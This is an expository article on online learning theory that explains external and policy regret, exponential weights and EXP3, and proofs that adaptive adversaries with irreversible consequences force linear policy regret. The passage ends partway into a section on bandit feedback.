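# Adaptive adversaries and linear regret in online learning

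## The repeated game, regret and the kinds of adversary

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies algorithms which act repeatedly and learn as they go. In each of T rounds, the algorithm, called the learner, picks one action from a fixed list, suffers a loss between 0 (best) and 1 (worst), and finds out something about how the actions did. The actions might be stocks to own for a day, advertisements to put on a page, or routes for sending data across a network. Online learning theory looks for guarantees that hold whatever the losses turn out to be, rather than assuming, as much of statistics does, that the data come from some fixed distribution.

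No algorithm can guarantee a small total loss, since every action might be bad in every round. The theory instead measures a learner by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of a comparator, usually the single action that does best over all T rounds. In many settings, simple algorithms make the average regret per round shrink toward zero. The difficulty comes when losses depend on the learner's earlier actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proved in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that some environments of this kind force regret to grow in proportion to T, if the comparator's loss is defined as what the learner would have incurred by playing the comparator in every round. The result depends on that definition and on exactly how past actions can affect losses.

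### One round of the game

A round has four steps.

1. The learner fixes a probability distribution over its actions, using what it saw in earlier rounds.
2. The adversary, meaning whatever sets the losses, fixes a loss for every action.
3. A random draw from the distribution picks the action, and the learner suffers that action's loss.
4. The learner receives feedback.

Papers order the first two steps differently. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) has the adversary move first, while *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) has both sides move at once. The order makes little difference as long as the adversary commits to its losses before the learner's random draw. The adversary may use the results of past randomisation but not of the current one,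 as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) explains. A learner that never randomises lacks this protection, because anyone who knows the algorithm can compute its next action.

Feedback comes in two standard forms. With full information, the learner sees the loss of every action, as an investor who owns one stock can see the closing prices of all the others. With bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because a gambler who plays one machine doesn't learn what the others would have paid. In the full-information setting, writers often call the actions experts, since an action may stand for following a forecaster's advice.

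Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use "adversary" for the mechanism that sets the gains, and *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) treats "environment" as a synonym. An adversary in this sense need not be malicious. The weather is one, and so are the users of a website. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives several such examples: people who slowly get used to a new page layout and come to dislike the old one, readers whose tastes shift with the news that an algorithm selects for them, and customers who try a product at a discount, like it, and later pay full price. Theorists keep the hostile word because a guarantee that covers every possible mechanism also covers the hostile ones.

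### Losses as functions of the history

Write $x_1,\dots,x_t$ for the actions that the learner takes in rounds 1 to t. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe the adversary by one function per round, so that the loss in round t is

$$f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

The last argument is there only because different actions carry different losses in the same round. The earlier arguments represent the adversary's reaction to the past, and one can classify adversaries by how much of that past they use.

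An *oblivious* adversary uses none of it. For any two pasts, $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},x_t)=f_t(x'_1,\dots,x'_{t-1},x_t)$, and the notation shortens to $\ell_t(x_t)$. An investor too small to move prices faces an adversary like this. A *memory-bounded* adversary with memory m uses only the current action and the m before it, $x_{t-m},\dots,x_t$. If the investor's broker charges a fee for every change of stock, the loss becomes $\ell_t(x_t)$ plus the fee whenever $x_t\neq x_{t-1}$, and the memory is 1. An *adaptive* adversary, without further qualification, may use everything, so that a choice in round 1 can still raise the losses a million rounds later. (The counting varies. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) includes the learner's current policy among the m, which makes its memory one larger for the same adversary.)

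An adversary who writes down $f_1,\dots,f_T$ before play begins may look weaker than one who watches and responds, but the two are equally strong. Take two actions, A and B, and three rounds. Before round 3 the learner can have produced four pasts: AA, AB, BA and BB. A live adversary that follows a definite rule would answer each of them with some pair of losses. Write down all four pairs, do the same for the shorter pasts, and the result is a table of 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 numbers. Reading losses off the table as play unfolds reproduces the live adversary exactly. (An oblivious adversary needs only 6 numbers, and one with memory 1 needs 10.)

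The number of entries roughly doubles with each extra round, so the table for a thousand rounds is too large to write out. But the theory places no limit on the adversary's computing power, so the table only has to exist. A guarantee that holds for every table also covers an adversary that randomises, because the adversary can toss all its coins beforehand, which amounts to choosing one table at random.

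The table also has entries for histories that never happen. A game follows only one path through the table, and the other entries specify what the adversary would have done if the learner had acted differently. Without them, what a comparator "would have suffered" would be undefined.

### External regret and policy regret

Let $X_t$ be the action that the random draw picks in round t, and let y range over the fixed actions that serve as comparators. *External regret* is

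$$\max_{y}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\right]$$

and *policy regret* is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right]-\min_{y}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

External regret and policy regret both start from the learner's expected loss but subtract different quantities. External regret subtracts the expected loss of playing y in each round with the learner's past actions unchanged, so the adversary still reacts to $X_1,\dots,X_{t-1}$. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe this as a situation in which the learner "somehow manages to secretly play" a different sequence. Policy regret subtracts the expected loss of playing y from the first round, with the adversary reacting to y.

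(Strictly, the first formula defines external *pseudo-regret*. Some authors take the maximum inside the expectation, which lets the comparator profit from hindsight about the random draws, and the result is never smaller.)

A website that chooses between two layouts each day shows the difference between policy regret and external regret. Layout A, the old one, has a loss of 0.6 every day. Layout B confuses visitors who are not used to it, so its loss is 1 on the first day or after a day of A, and only 0.3 after a day of B. This is a harmless adaptive adversary with memory 1. Over three days, the two constant policies have total losses of 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8 for A and 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6 for B. Policy regret always compares the learner's loss with the smaller total, 1.6, while the benchmark for external regret must be recalculated for each sequence of play.

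| Learner's play | Learner's loss | A, against the actual past | B, against the actual past | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, B, B | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, B | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the first row, the learner keeps the old layout and has no external regret. Its visitors had no practice with B, so switching on any one of the three days would have brought a loss of 1 that day. These one-day losses add up to 3.0, a total no real policy would incur, because showing B throughout confuses visitors only once. External regret therefore gives the first two rows the same score, although the second learner did better. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) traces this oddity to the benchmark, which depends on the learner's actions: in the table, B's total varies between 1.6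 and 3.0. Whether that disqualifies external regret is disputed.

The two regrets are equal against an oblivious adversary. If $f_t$ ignores the past, then $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)$ and $f_t(y,\dots,y)$ both equal $\ell_t(y)$, so the subtracted sums agree term by term. Suppose that B's losses on the three days had been 1, 0.3 and 0.3 for a reason unrelated to what the site showed before, such as a server fault on the first day. Then B's total would be 1.6 whatever the site had shown, and the learner that stuck to A would have a regret of 0.2 by either measure.

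### Linear and sublinear regret

Three rounds are too few to show whether an algorithm is learning, so we look at how its regret grows with the number of rounds T. Regret is *linear* if it grows in proportion to T, so that the average regret per round does not go to zero, and *sublinear* if it grows more slowly, so that the average does go to zero. A *no-regret learner* is an algorithm with sublinear external regret.

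Policy regret is linear in the website example. A learner that shows A for T days loses 0.6T, while showing B throughout would lose 0.3T + 0.7, so its policy regret is 0.3T − 0.7. An example of sublinear regret is the exponential weights algorithm, which has regret of at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln K}$ with full information and K actions. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this theorem from the 2006 monograph by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. The middle row below has the rate $T^{2/3}$, which appears repeatedly in work on memory-bounded adversaries.

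| Regret | T = 1,000 | Per round | T = 1,000,000 | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, 2 actions (bound) | 18.6 | 0.019 | 589 | 0.0006 |
| T to the power 2/3 | 100 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Always A on the website (policy regret) | 299.3 | 0.299 | 299,999.3 | 0.300 |

Total regret grows in all three rows. Average regret falls in the first two but not in the last, where a thousand times more experience does not help the learner. The stubborn learner is a bad algorithm, so its failure does not show that a better one must fail too. Sublinear regret alone does not guarantee a low total loss. If every action loses 1 in every round, any learner has zero regret but a high total loss.

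### Exponential weights and EXP3

Exponential weights, also known as Hedge, is the standard no-regret learner for full information. It keeps a weight for each action, and a step size η (eta) controls how fast the weights change.

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, draw an action with probability proportional to its weight.
3. When the losses come in, multiply each action's weight by $e^{-\eta\cdot\text{loss}}$, and go back to step 2.

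For two actions and T = 1,000, the usual choice $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln K/T}$ is about 0.074. If the first-round losses are 0.6 for A and 1 for B, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to about 0.507. The step is small by design, because a learner that always jumped to the current leading action would be easy to predict.

The reason it works fits in a few lines. Follow the sum of all the weights, which starts at K. When the learner's expected loss in a round is high, much of the weight sits on bad actions and the sum falls sharply: its logarithm drops by at least η times the expected loss, less a correction of at most η²/8. Yet the sum can never fall below the weight of the best action, which after T rounds is $e^{-\eta L^*}$, where $L^*$ is that action's total loss. Putting the two facts together gives

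$$\text{learner's expected loss}-L^*\ \le\ \frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A small η makes the first term large because the learner is slow to leave bad actions, and a large η makes the second term large because the learner overreacts to noise. The choice of η above balances the two and yields the bound $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln K}$. No algorithm can improve on the order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ in the worst case, as *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes. For example, if a fair coin toss determines each loss, every learner has an expected loss of T/2, but the best of the K actions will have lost less than that by an amount of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$.

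With bandit feedback, the learner cannot carry out step 3 because it does not know the losses of the actions it did not choose. EXP3 ("exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation") uses estimates of the losses instead. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe it as follows.

1. Draw an action from the current probabilities and observe its loss.
2. Divide that loss by the probability with which the action came up. This is the estimate for the chosen action. The estimate for every other action is 0.
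3. Update the weights as before, with the estimates in place of the losses.

If the learner takes an action with probability 1/4 and that action loses 0.5, the estimated loss is 2 when the learner takes it and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.5. The estimate is thus right on average for every action, though it varies widely for actions the learner rarely takes. Against an oblivious adversary, the regret of EXP3 is at most $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$, or about 53 for two actions at T = 1,000 and 1,665 at T = 1,000,000. This bound is larger than the full-information bound by a factor of order $\sqrt{K}$, which the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) counts as small, and both bounds grow at the same rate in T.

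The argument for exponential weights used only the losses that occurred, so the guarantee also holds against an adaptive adversary. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* states it in that form, with the "best-observed arm", the action that did best on the observed losses, as the comparator. This guarantee covers only external regret. On the website, exponential weights begins by showing each layout about half the time, so B follows A about as often as it follows B and has an average loss of 0.65, against 0.6 for A. As the weights shift toward A, visitors get less practice with B and its average loss rises. With a small η, the algorithm nearly always ends up showing A almost every day. Its external regret per day goes to zero while its policy regret per day approaches 0.3.

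## Proofs that no learner can avoid linear policy regret

Exponential weights does badly on the website because it never shows the new layout for long enough. A better algorithm could show each layout for a week, find that B averages 0.4 a day (1 on the first day and 0.3 on the other six) against 0.6 for A, and settle on B. In some other environments, no better algorithm exists. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved in a few lines that for every learner there is an adaptive adversary that makes the learner's policy regret grow in proportion to T.

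### Punishing the first action

Suppose the learner has k actions, with k at least 2.

1. Look at the distribution from which the learner draws its first action. No feedback has arrived yet, so this distribution depends only on the algorithm. Pick an action y that has a positive probability p of coming up.
2. Set every loss in round 1 to 0.
3. In every later round, give all actions a loss of 1 if the learner's first action was y, and a loss of 0 if it was not. From round 2 on, the loss thus depends on $x_1$ alone.
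4. Work out the learner's expected loss. With probability p it starts with y and loses 1 in each of the remaining T − 1 rounds. Otherwise it loses nothing. The expected loss is p(T − 1).
5. Work out the comparator's loss. Playing any action other than y in every round means starting with that action, so the total loss is 0.

The policy regret is therefore p(T − 1). (The published proof has pT, which ignores the free first round and makes no difference to the rate.)

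External regret is exactly zero in the same game. It replaces only the current action and leaves $X_1$ unchanged, and from round 2 on the current action has no effect on the loss, so every term of the sum is zero. EXP3's guarantee against adaptive adversaries therefore still holds, but any other algorithm would satisfy the same guarantee.

If p could shrink as T grows, p(T − 1) might not be linear in T. For example, a learner that knows T in advance could choose y in the first round with probability 1/T, which would keep its expected loss below 1. The adversary prevents this by choosing y to be the learner's most likely first action. The probabilities of the k actions add up to 1, so the largest, p, is at least 1/k, and the policy regret is at least (T − 1)/k for every T.

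With two actions and T = 1,000, the result depends on how the learner opens:

| Probability that the learner starts with A | Action that the adversary punishes | p | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 999 |
| 0.9 | A | 0.9 | 899.1 |
| 0.5 | either | 0.5 | 499.5 |
| 0.2 | B | 0.8 | 799.2 |

The learner does best by choosing its first action with a fair coin toss. Its loss is then 999 in half of the games and zero in the other half, for an average of 499.5.

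An adversary that punishes one first action guarantees a policy regret of only (T − 1)/k, which is 99.9 for a learner with k = 10 actions and T = 1,000 rounds. The adversary can force more regret by sparing one action instead. It picks the action the learner is least likely to play first, which has a probability of at most 1/k, and assigns a loss of 1 in every later round unless the learner started with that action. The policy regret is then at least (1 − 1/k)(T − 1), or 899.1 in the same example. This bound grows with the number of actions because only one first action is safe.

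### A secret opening string

The number of options grows much faster if the decisive choice is a sequence of actions. *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* (De Farias and Megiddo, 2003) gives an example based on Matching Pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The learner loses 1 if the coins match and wins 1 if they differ. Its opponent has a secret string of heads and tails of length s and plays as follows.

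1. In rounds 1 to s, toss a fair coin.
2. From round s + 1 on, show tails every time if the learner's first s choices spelled out the secret string. If they did not, keep tossing the coin for ever.

The comparators here are experts that each play their own string for s rounds and then always play heads. One of them has the right string.

Against a fair coin every choice earns 0 on average, so the opening rounds contribute nothing to anyone's expected total. After them, the expert with the right string wins 1 in each of the T − s remaining rounds. The learner can do the same only if its own opening happens to spell the string. The opponent's coin tosses carry no information about the string, so each of the $2^s$ possible openings has the same probability of coming up whichever string is the secret. At least one opening has a probability of $2^{-s}$ or less. Let that one be the secret. The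 learner then expects to win at most $2^{-s}(T-s)$, and its expected shortfall is at least

$$(1-2^{-s})(T-s).$$

For s = 10 and T = 1,000 there are 1,024 openings. The right expert wins 990 on average and the learner at most 0.97, a shortfall of about 989. Wins and losses of 1 span a range of 2, so the shortfall is about 494.5 when losses are scaled from 0 to 1. Lengthening the string lowers the learner's chance of a match but also leaves fewer rounds in which a match produces wins. On the original scale, the shortfall is 499.5 with s = 1 and about 900 with s = 100.

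A learner that misses the string breaks even on average, as it would in any fair game. It never finds out what it missed, because an opponent with no secret string would also toss a fair coin in every round.

### An environment that punishes change

Avoiding decisive choices does not always protect a learner, because trying a new action can itself be decisive. Poland and Hutter (2005) describe such an environment in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* and call it "unfair". It has two experts, one that always plays 0 and one that always plays 1. The learner loses nothing while it repeats its first action, as in 00000 or 111. Once it has changed its action, as in 001, both actions incur a loss of 1 in every later round. Any sensible strategy soon tries both actions and then loses 1 per round forever, while either expert alone would have lost nothing.

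This environment does not defeat every learner. One that picks an action and never changes it has no regret here, though it would do badly in many ordinary environments where its action happens to be the worse one. A small modification turns that dilemma into a proof. Take T = 1,000, bandit feedback, and two environments:

- The trap charges 0.5 a round while the learner repeats its first action, and 1 in every round after its first change.
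- The harmless environment always charges 0.5 for A and 0 for B.

A learner that starts with A sees a loss of 0.5 every round in both environments until it tries B. If it tries B by round 500, its total loss in the trap is at least 250 higher than if it had stayed with A. If it waits longer, its loss in the harmless environment is already 250 higher than if it had played B from the start. The same argument applies to a learner that starts with B if A and B are swapped in the harmless environment. A learner can reduce its regret by randomising both its first action and the time of its first change, but in one of these environments its policy regret is still at least T/16, or 62.5. This bound is 250 halved twice, once because at least half of the learner's games start with its more likely first action, and again because splitting those games between early and late changes reduces the loss by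 at most half.

### The role of irreversibility

In all these constructions, a choice by the learner affects every later loss, and the learner can't observe anything beforehand that would help it choose. Both conditions matter. If the adversary of Theorem 1 stopped punishing after 20 rounds, starting with y would add 20 to the learner's loss however long the game lasted, and the average regret would go to zero. If the learner in Matching Pennies could read the secret string before playing, it would play that string. De Farias and Megiddo attribute the difficulty to the learner having only one chance to guess and no way to recover from a mistake.

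Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, studied the same difficulty for agents that collect rewards in an unknown environment. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, the agent can still reach the best long-run average reward. An environment with a trap is not recoverable. They also showed that recoverability is not enough for learning, because recovery can be too slow.

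Their example has two actions, *a* and *b*. Action *a* always gives a reward of 1. In one environment, *b* never gives a reward. In each of the others, *b* gives a reward of 2, but only after the agent has played *a* some minimum number of times and has then played *b* more often in a row than it has played *a* in total. That minimum differs between environments and has no upper limit. An agent that has played *a* 100 times therefore needs 101 unrewarded rounds of *b* to test whether *b* has begun to give a reward. No mistake is permanent, because the agent can always recover from *k* bad rounds by giving up about *k* in reward. But if *b* never gives a reward, an agent that keeps testing on larger and larger scales sees its average reward repeatedly fall below 1/2, when it could have had 1. An agent that stops testing misses the reward of 2 in some other environment. Ryabko and Hutter proved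 that learning is possible if the reward lost in recovering from *k* bad actions grows more slowly than *k*, provided that the candidate environments can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. So if the learner has no warning, mistakes that take as long to undo as they took to make can have the same effect as permanent damage.

The constructions need very little from the adversary. It doesn't have to be malicious, since its fixed rule for the losses could equally describe a machine that breaks when someone starts it the wrong way. It doesn't rely on computing power either, since the adversary of Theorem 1 stores only one bit, which records whether the first action was y. Its memory is still unlimited in the formal sense, because the loss in round 1,000,000 depends on the action in round 1. The adversary also doesn't have to see the learner's random draw before setting the losses, because it fixes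 its whole rule before round 1 and reacts only to actions the learner has already taken.

The adversary need not know which algorithm it faces. Suppose that it tosses a fair coin before round 1 to decide whether to punish A or B. Every learner then has an expected loss of (T − 1)/2, while one of the two constant actions, depending on how the coin fell, would have lost nothing. In Theorem 1 the adversary may depend on the learner, whereas *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* restates the result as one adversary against which any algorithm has linear policy regret. The restatement holds for the adversary with the coin, if the comparator is the best action for the way the coin fell. It is false for a single fixed table of losses, because a learner that always plays B loses nothing against a table that punishes A.

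### Why familiar remedies fail

Randomising protects a learner against an opponent that relies on predicting its next action, as attacks tailored to one algorithm do. In Theorem 1, it lowers the probability of the fatal opening from 1 to 1/k and cannot lower it further. It also helps only once, because a single draw settles all the remaining rounds, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem an unlucky draw affects only one round and later draws make up for it.

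Exploring more makes matters worse if trying an action causes the damage. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a general version of this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents that are guaranteed, in any environment a computer could simulate, to eventually behave as well as is possible from their current position. Such an agent can never rule out that some untried course of action is better, so it must keep trying everything, infinitely often. With probability 1, either destruction happens or the agent loses the ability to bring it about, which the paper calls incapacitation. This is because destruction eventually happens if it stays within reach, with at least some fixed probability at each of infinitely many opportunities. The proof assumes that no course of action brings almost maximal reward forever, because an agent that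 found one could stop exploring.

Full information fails for a different reason, which is that the learner sees only the losses that follow its actual past actions. In Theorem 1 the losses in round 1 are all 0, and in each later round they are all 1 or all 0, so the feedback never distinguishes one action from another. The useful information is the loss in round 2 after a different first action, and no form of feedback about the current round includes it. Even if the learner saw that loss in round 2, it would be too late to change its first action. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues accordingly list regret of order T against unrestricted adaptive adversaries under both full information and bandit feedback.

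### Are these environments contrived?

Irreversible steps are common outside the proofs, even if an opponent that waits for a secret password is odd. According to *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), most physical systems would break before a learner had explored them reasonably well. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, mention surgical robots and self-driving cars, and point out that a car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. They argue that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) makes the same criticism of most algorithms with formal regret bounds.

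Software has irreversible steps too. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies the actions of agents built on large language models, and one class contains actions that can't be compensated for, or can be only at a prohibitive cost. One can always delete the latest part of such an agent's own record of events, but this does not undo the agent's effects on the outside world.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a simple example. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps, so a delivery nets 90 points, or 9 per step. A safe detour takes 20 steps and nets 80 points, or 4 per step. After a few trips the direct route looks more than twice as good, but it leads through a crowd, and each trip carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. On average, the robot completes 99 deliveries and earns about 8,900 points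 before someone destroys it. A robot on the detour passes that total after about 2,230 steps and continues to earn 4 points per step, so the policy regret of the direct route grows linearly from then on.

The robot, however, meets only one of the two conditions. The damage is permanent, but anyone who knows about the crowd can send the robot round it from the start. Most real irreversible steps seem to be like this. Drivers, for example, can learn that crashing is bad without having to crash. The learner in Theorem 1 has no such knowledge, because its guarantee must cover every possible table of losses, including pairs of tables that look identical until it is too late. Plaut and colleagues describe the problem as an unexplored action that the agent can neither neglect nor risk, because it may lead to paradise or to disaster. The purest example dates back at least to *A Theory of Universal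 Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), in which the first action brings a reward of either 1 for ever or 0 for ever and the agent cannot tell which. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* repeats the example under the name "HeavenHell". Knowledge about the environment, or a supervisor who can warn the learner, removes the problem by ruling out some of the tables.

The theorem shows only that no algorithm has sublinear policy regret against all adaptive adversaries, and this holds even if the environments in the proof are contrived. The objection that they are contrived does have some force against careless uses of the theorem, which doesn't imply that every reactive environment is hard. The website, for example, is easy because a week's trial of each layout is enough. A learner can also succeed in a particular game, since one that chooses between two actions with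 a fair coin escapes the adversary of Theorem 1 half of the time. How often environments with these traps occur is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't answer.

Both before and after 2012, researchers who allowed losses to depend on past actions used weaker performance measures, restricted the adversary, or both. Competitive analysis, an older field that allows losses to depend on the whole past, uses weaker measures such as the ratio of the algorithm's loss to the best possible loss, as Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note. Poland and Hutter kept their unfair environment but compared the learner with an expert put in the learner's own situation, which reflects the objection that policy regret is an unfair benchmark. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) cites the 2012 result, then proves a bound on external regret only, for an adversary whose delayed reactions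 limit its effective memory. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* keeps policy regret but assumes that the adversary has memory m and a fixed response rule. A learner that keeps one policy for m episodes in a row therefore faces the same response as if it had played that policy from the start.

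## Adversaries who can predict or see the learner's choice

The adversary of Theorem 1 reacts only to an action that the learner has already taken, so it never has to guess the next one. Other adversaries do aim at the next action, and the harm they can do depends on what they know when they set the losses for a round. An adversary may know

- the learner's past actions,
- the distribution from which the learner is about to draw, or
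- the drawn action itself.

The standard game allows the first two kinds of knowledge and rules out the third. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* calls an adversary under this restriction "non-anticipating". An adversary can usually compute the learner's distribution from the algorithm and its inputs. For exponential weights, the inputs are the past losses, which the adversary chose, so even an oblivious adversary can work out every distribution before round 1. EXP3's distribution also depends on the learner's earlier actions, so an adversary has to observe those actions to compute it.

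### Learners that never randomise

If a learner is deterministic, an adversary that knows its distribution over actions also knows which action it will take. Suppose the learner has two actions and the adversary runs a copy of its algorithm. In each round, the adversary uses the copy to predict the learner's next action, then gives that action a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0.

The learner then loses 1 in every round, or T in total. The losses of A and B add up to 1 in every round, or T in total, so the better action loses at most T/2. The external regret is at least T/2. With K actions, the same argument shows that the regret is at least (1 − 1/K)T.

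For example, the rule "follow the leader" plays the action with the smallest total loss so far, and plays A if there is a tie.

| Round | Totals so far (A, B) | Learner plays | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | B | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2, 1 | B | 0 | 1 |

After four rounds the learner has lost 4 and each action has lost 2. After 1,000 rounds the figures are 1,000 and 500.

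The adversary can run its copy of the learner through all T rounds beforehand and write down the losses, without watching the learner play. Losses fixed in advance are oblivious by definition, yet the learner does exactly as badly against them as against an adversary that reacts to its choices. The harm comes entirely from the learner's predictability. Because the losses are oblivious, the policy regret is also at least T/2. *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (2019) uses the same fact to extend a deterministic learner's guarantee against oblivious adversaries to adaptive ones.

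Even a partly predictable learner can have linear regret. If, in every round, one of its two actions has probability 0.9 and the adversary knows which, the adversary can give that action a loss of 1 and the other 0, which makes the expected regret at least 0.4T. Exponential weights avoids this by changing its probabilities slowly. Suppose that T = 1,000, the step size is the usual 0.074, and the adversary always gives the loss to the more likely action, or to A in a tie. The actions are equally likely in round 1, so A gets the loss. This raises B's probability to 0.519, so B gets the loss in round 2, and both probabilities return to 0.5. Over each pair of rounds, the learner loses 1.019 on average and each action loses 1. The expected regret after 1,000 rounds is 9.3, half the theorem's bound of 18.6.

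### Adversaries that see the draw

Randomising no longer helps if the adversary sees the draw before it sets the losses. In each round, the adversary can give the drawn action a loss of 1 and every other action a loss of 0. Over T rounds with K actions, the learner loses T and the best action loses at most T/K, so the regret is at least (1 − 1/K)T in every run. An attacker who can alter a reward after the learner acts has this power.

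The comparator's loss in this argument comes from the losses that the adversary posted. But a learner that actually played A in every round would have lost 1 each time, so every learner has zero policy regret against this adversary.

Convex losses are an exception. The attack needs a loss of 1 on the learner's action and 0 on all the alternatives, which convexity rules out if the learner can mix its actions. For example, if an investor can split money between stocks A and B, convexity means that the loss of any split is at most the average of the two stocks' losses, weighted by the share of money in each. So if an even split loses 1, at least one of the stocks must also lose 1.

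The investor can compute the exponential-weights probabilities and divide the money in those proportions instead of picking one stock at random. The loss is then at most the weighted average loss, which the exponential-weights proof bounds. That proof holds for any losses between 0 and 1, even if the adversary chooses them after seeing the current probabilities. So the investor's regret against the best single stock is at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln K}$, even though the investor is deterministic and the adversary sees the current action. A website that has to show one layout or the other cannot use this method, because it cannot show a mixture of the two.

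Mayo (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Bounds for Online Linear Optimisation on ℓp Balls*, studied linear losses, a special case of convex ones, with a learner that picks points in a ball. In the Euclidean ball, the learner takes the point follow the leader would play, which is the point on the surface that would have done best so far, and moves it towards the centre. Its regret is at most $71(1+\sqrt{\Delta})$, where Δ measures how far the losses have cancelled each other out and never exceeds T. This bound holds even against adversaries who see the current action, and the matching lower bound needs only oblivious losses. Seeing the action therefore increases the regret an adversary can force in this problem by at most a constant factor.

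### Why fresh randomness is enough with full information

Suppose again that the list of actions is finite and that the adversary sets each round's losses before it can see the learner's draw. If the learner's distribution depends only on the losses of earlier rounds, and the learner makes a new independent draw in each round, then any regret bound R(T) that holds against every oblivious adversary also holds for external regret against adaptive adversaries.

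1. Let the learner play against an adaptive adversary, and record the losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_T$ that result.
2. In round t the adversary fixed $\ell_t$ before the draw from the distribution $p_t$. Averaged over that draw, the learner's loss was $\sum_i p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i)$.
3. Imagine an oblivious adversary who had written down the recorded losses in advance. The learner would have gone through the same distributions, because they depend only on the losses. The sum of the averages in step 2 is thus what the learner would have lost, in expectation, against that oblivious adversary, and it exceeds the best action's total by at most R(T).
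4. The learner's actual loss differs from this sum only by the luck of the draws, which averages out to zero. The expected regret is therefore at most R(T).

With probability 99%, luck adds no more than $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln 100}$ to the regret, which is 48 for T = 1,000. With two actions, the regret of exponential weights then stays below 67 in 99% of games, whatever the adaptive adversary does. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a high-probability reduction of this kind in an algorithm where two learners play against each other.

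The independent draws are essential, as the algorithm "follow the perturbed leader" shows. It adds random noise to each action's total loss and plays the action whose noisy total is smallest. Against a fixed sequence of losses, the learner's expected total loss is the same whether it draws the noise once or draws new noise every round, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Learning* (2016) gives this argument, which makes it possible to analyse the simpler one-draw version in a proof even though the algorithm draws new noise every round.

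An adaptive adversary can defeat the version that draws its noise only once. With two actions, this learner in effect picks a secret number D and plays A as long as A's total loss exceeds B's by less than D. Suppose that the learner starts with A. The adversary gives A a loss in every round until the learner switches to B, say when the gap reaches 12. The adversary then knows that the learner plays A at a gap of 11 and B at a gap of 12. It gives A a loss at 11 and B a loss at 12, which moves the gap back and forth between the two values. The learner therefore suffers a loss in nearly every remaining round, while B has a loss in only about half of them. If the learner draws new noise each round, its past actions carry no information about the current noise, and the attack fails. *Online Non-Convex Learning* (2019) proves that the bounds of two perturbed-leader algorithms carry over to adaptive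 adversaries.

For learners in general, *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* describes a wrapper that keeps many independent copies of the learner. In each round, the wrapper uses a copy whose predictions the adversary has not yet seen, and its expected regret stays within the learner's original bound R(T).

Some problems restrict fresh randomness. *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (2025) reports a result by Asi and colleagues about differential privacy, which requires that changing one round's data barely changes the probabilities of what the learner does. The parameter ε sets how much change is allowed. At ε = 1/√T, sublinear regret is possible against oblivious adversaries, but adaptive ones force linear regret on every private learner. This is consistent with the reduction because each new draw leaks a little about the losses, so a strict privacy requirement limits how many independent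 draws the learner can make.

How much an adversary gains from seeing the learner's choices also depends on the feedback the learner receives. *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026) compares an adversary who knows only the learner's past distributions with one who also sees the labels drawn from them. If the feedback shows the learner every acceptable label, the same problems are learnable against both adversaries. With less feedback, some problems are learnable against the first adversary but not the second.

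### Pseudo-regret and realised regret with bandit feedback

Step 3 of the reduction fails for EXP3 because its distributions depend on the losses it observes, which depend on its own draws. If EXP3 made different draws against the same recorded losses, its distributions would be different.

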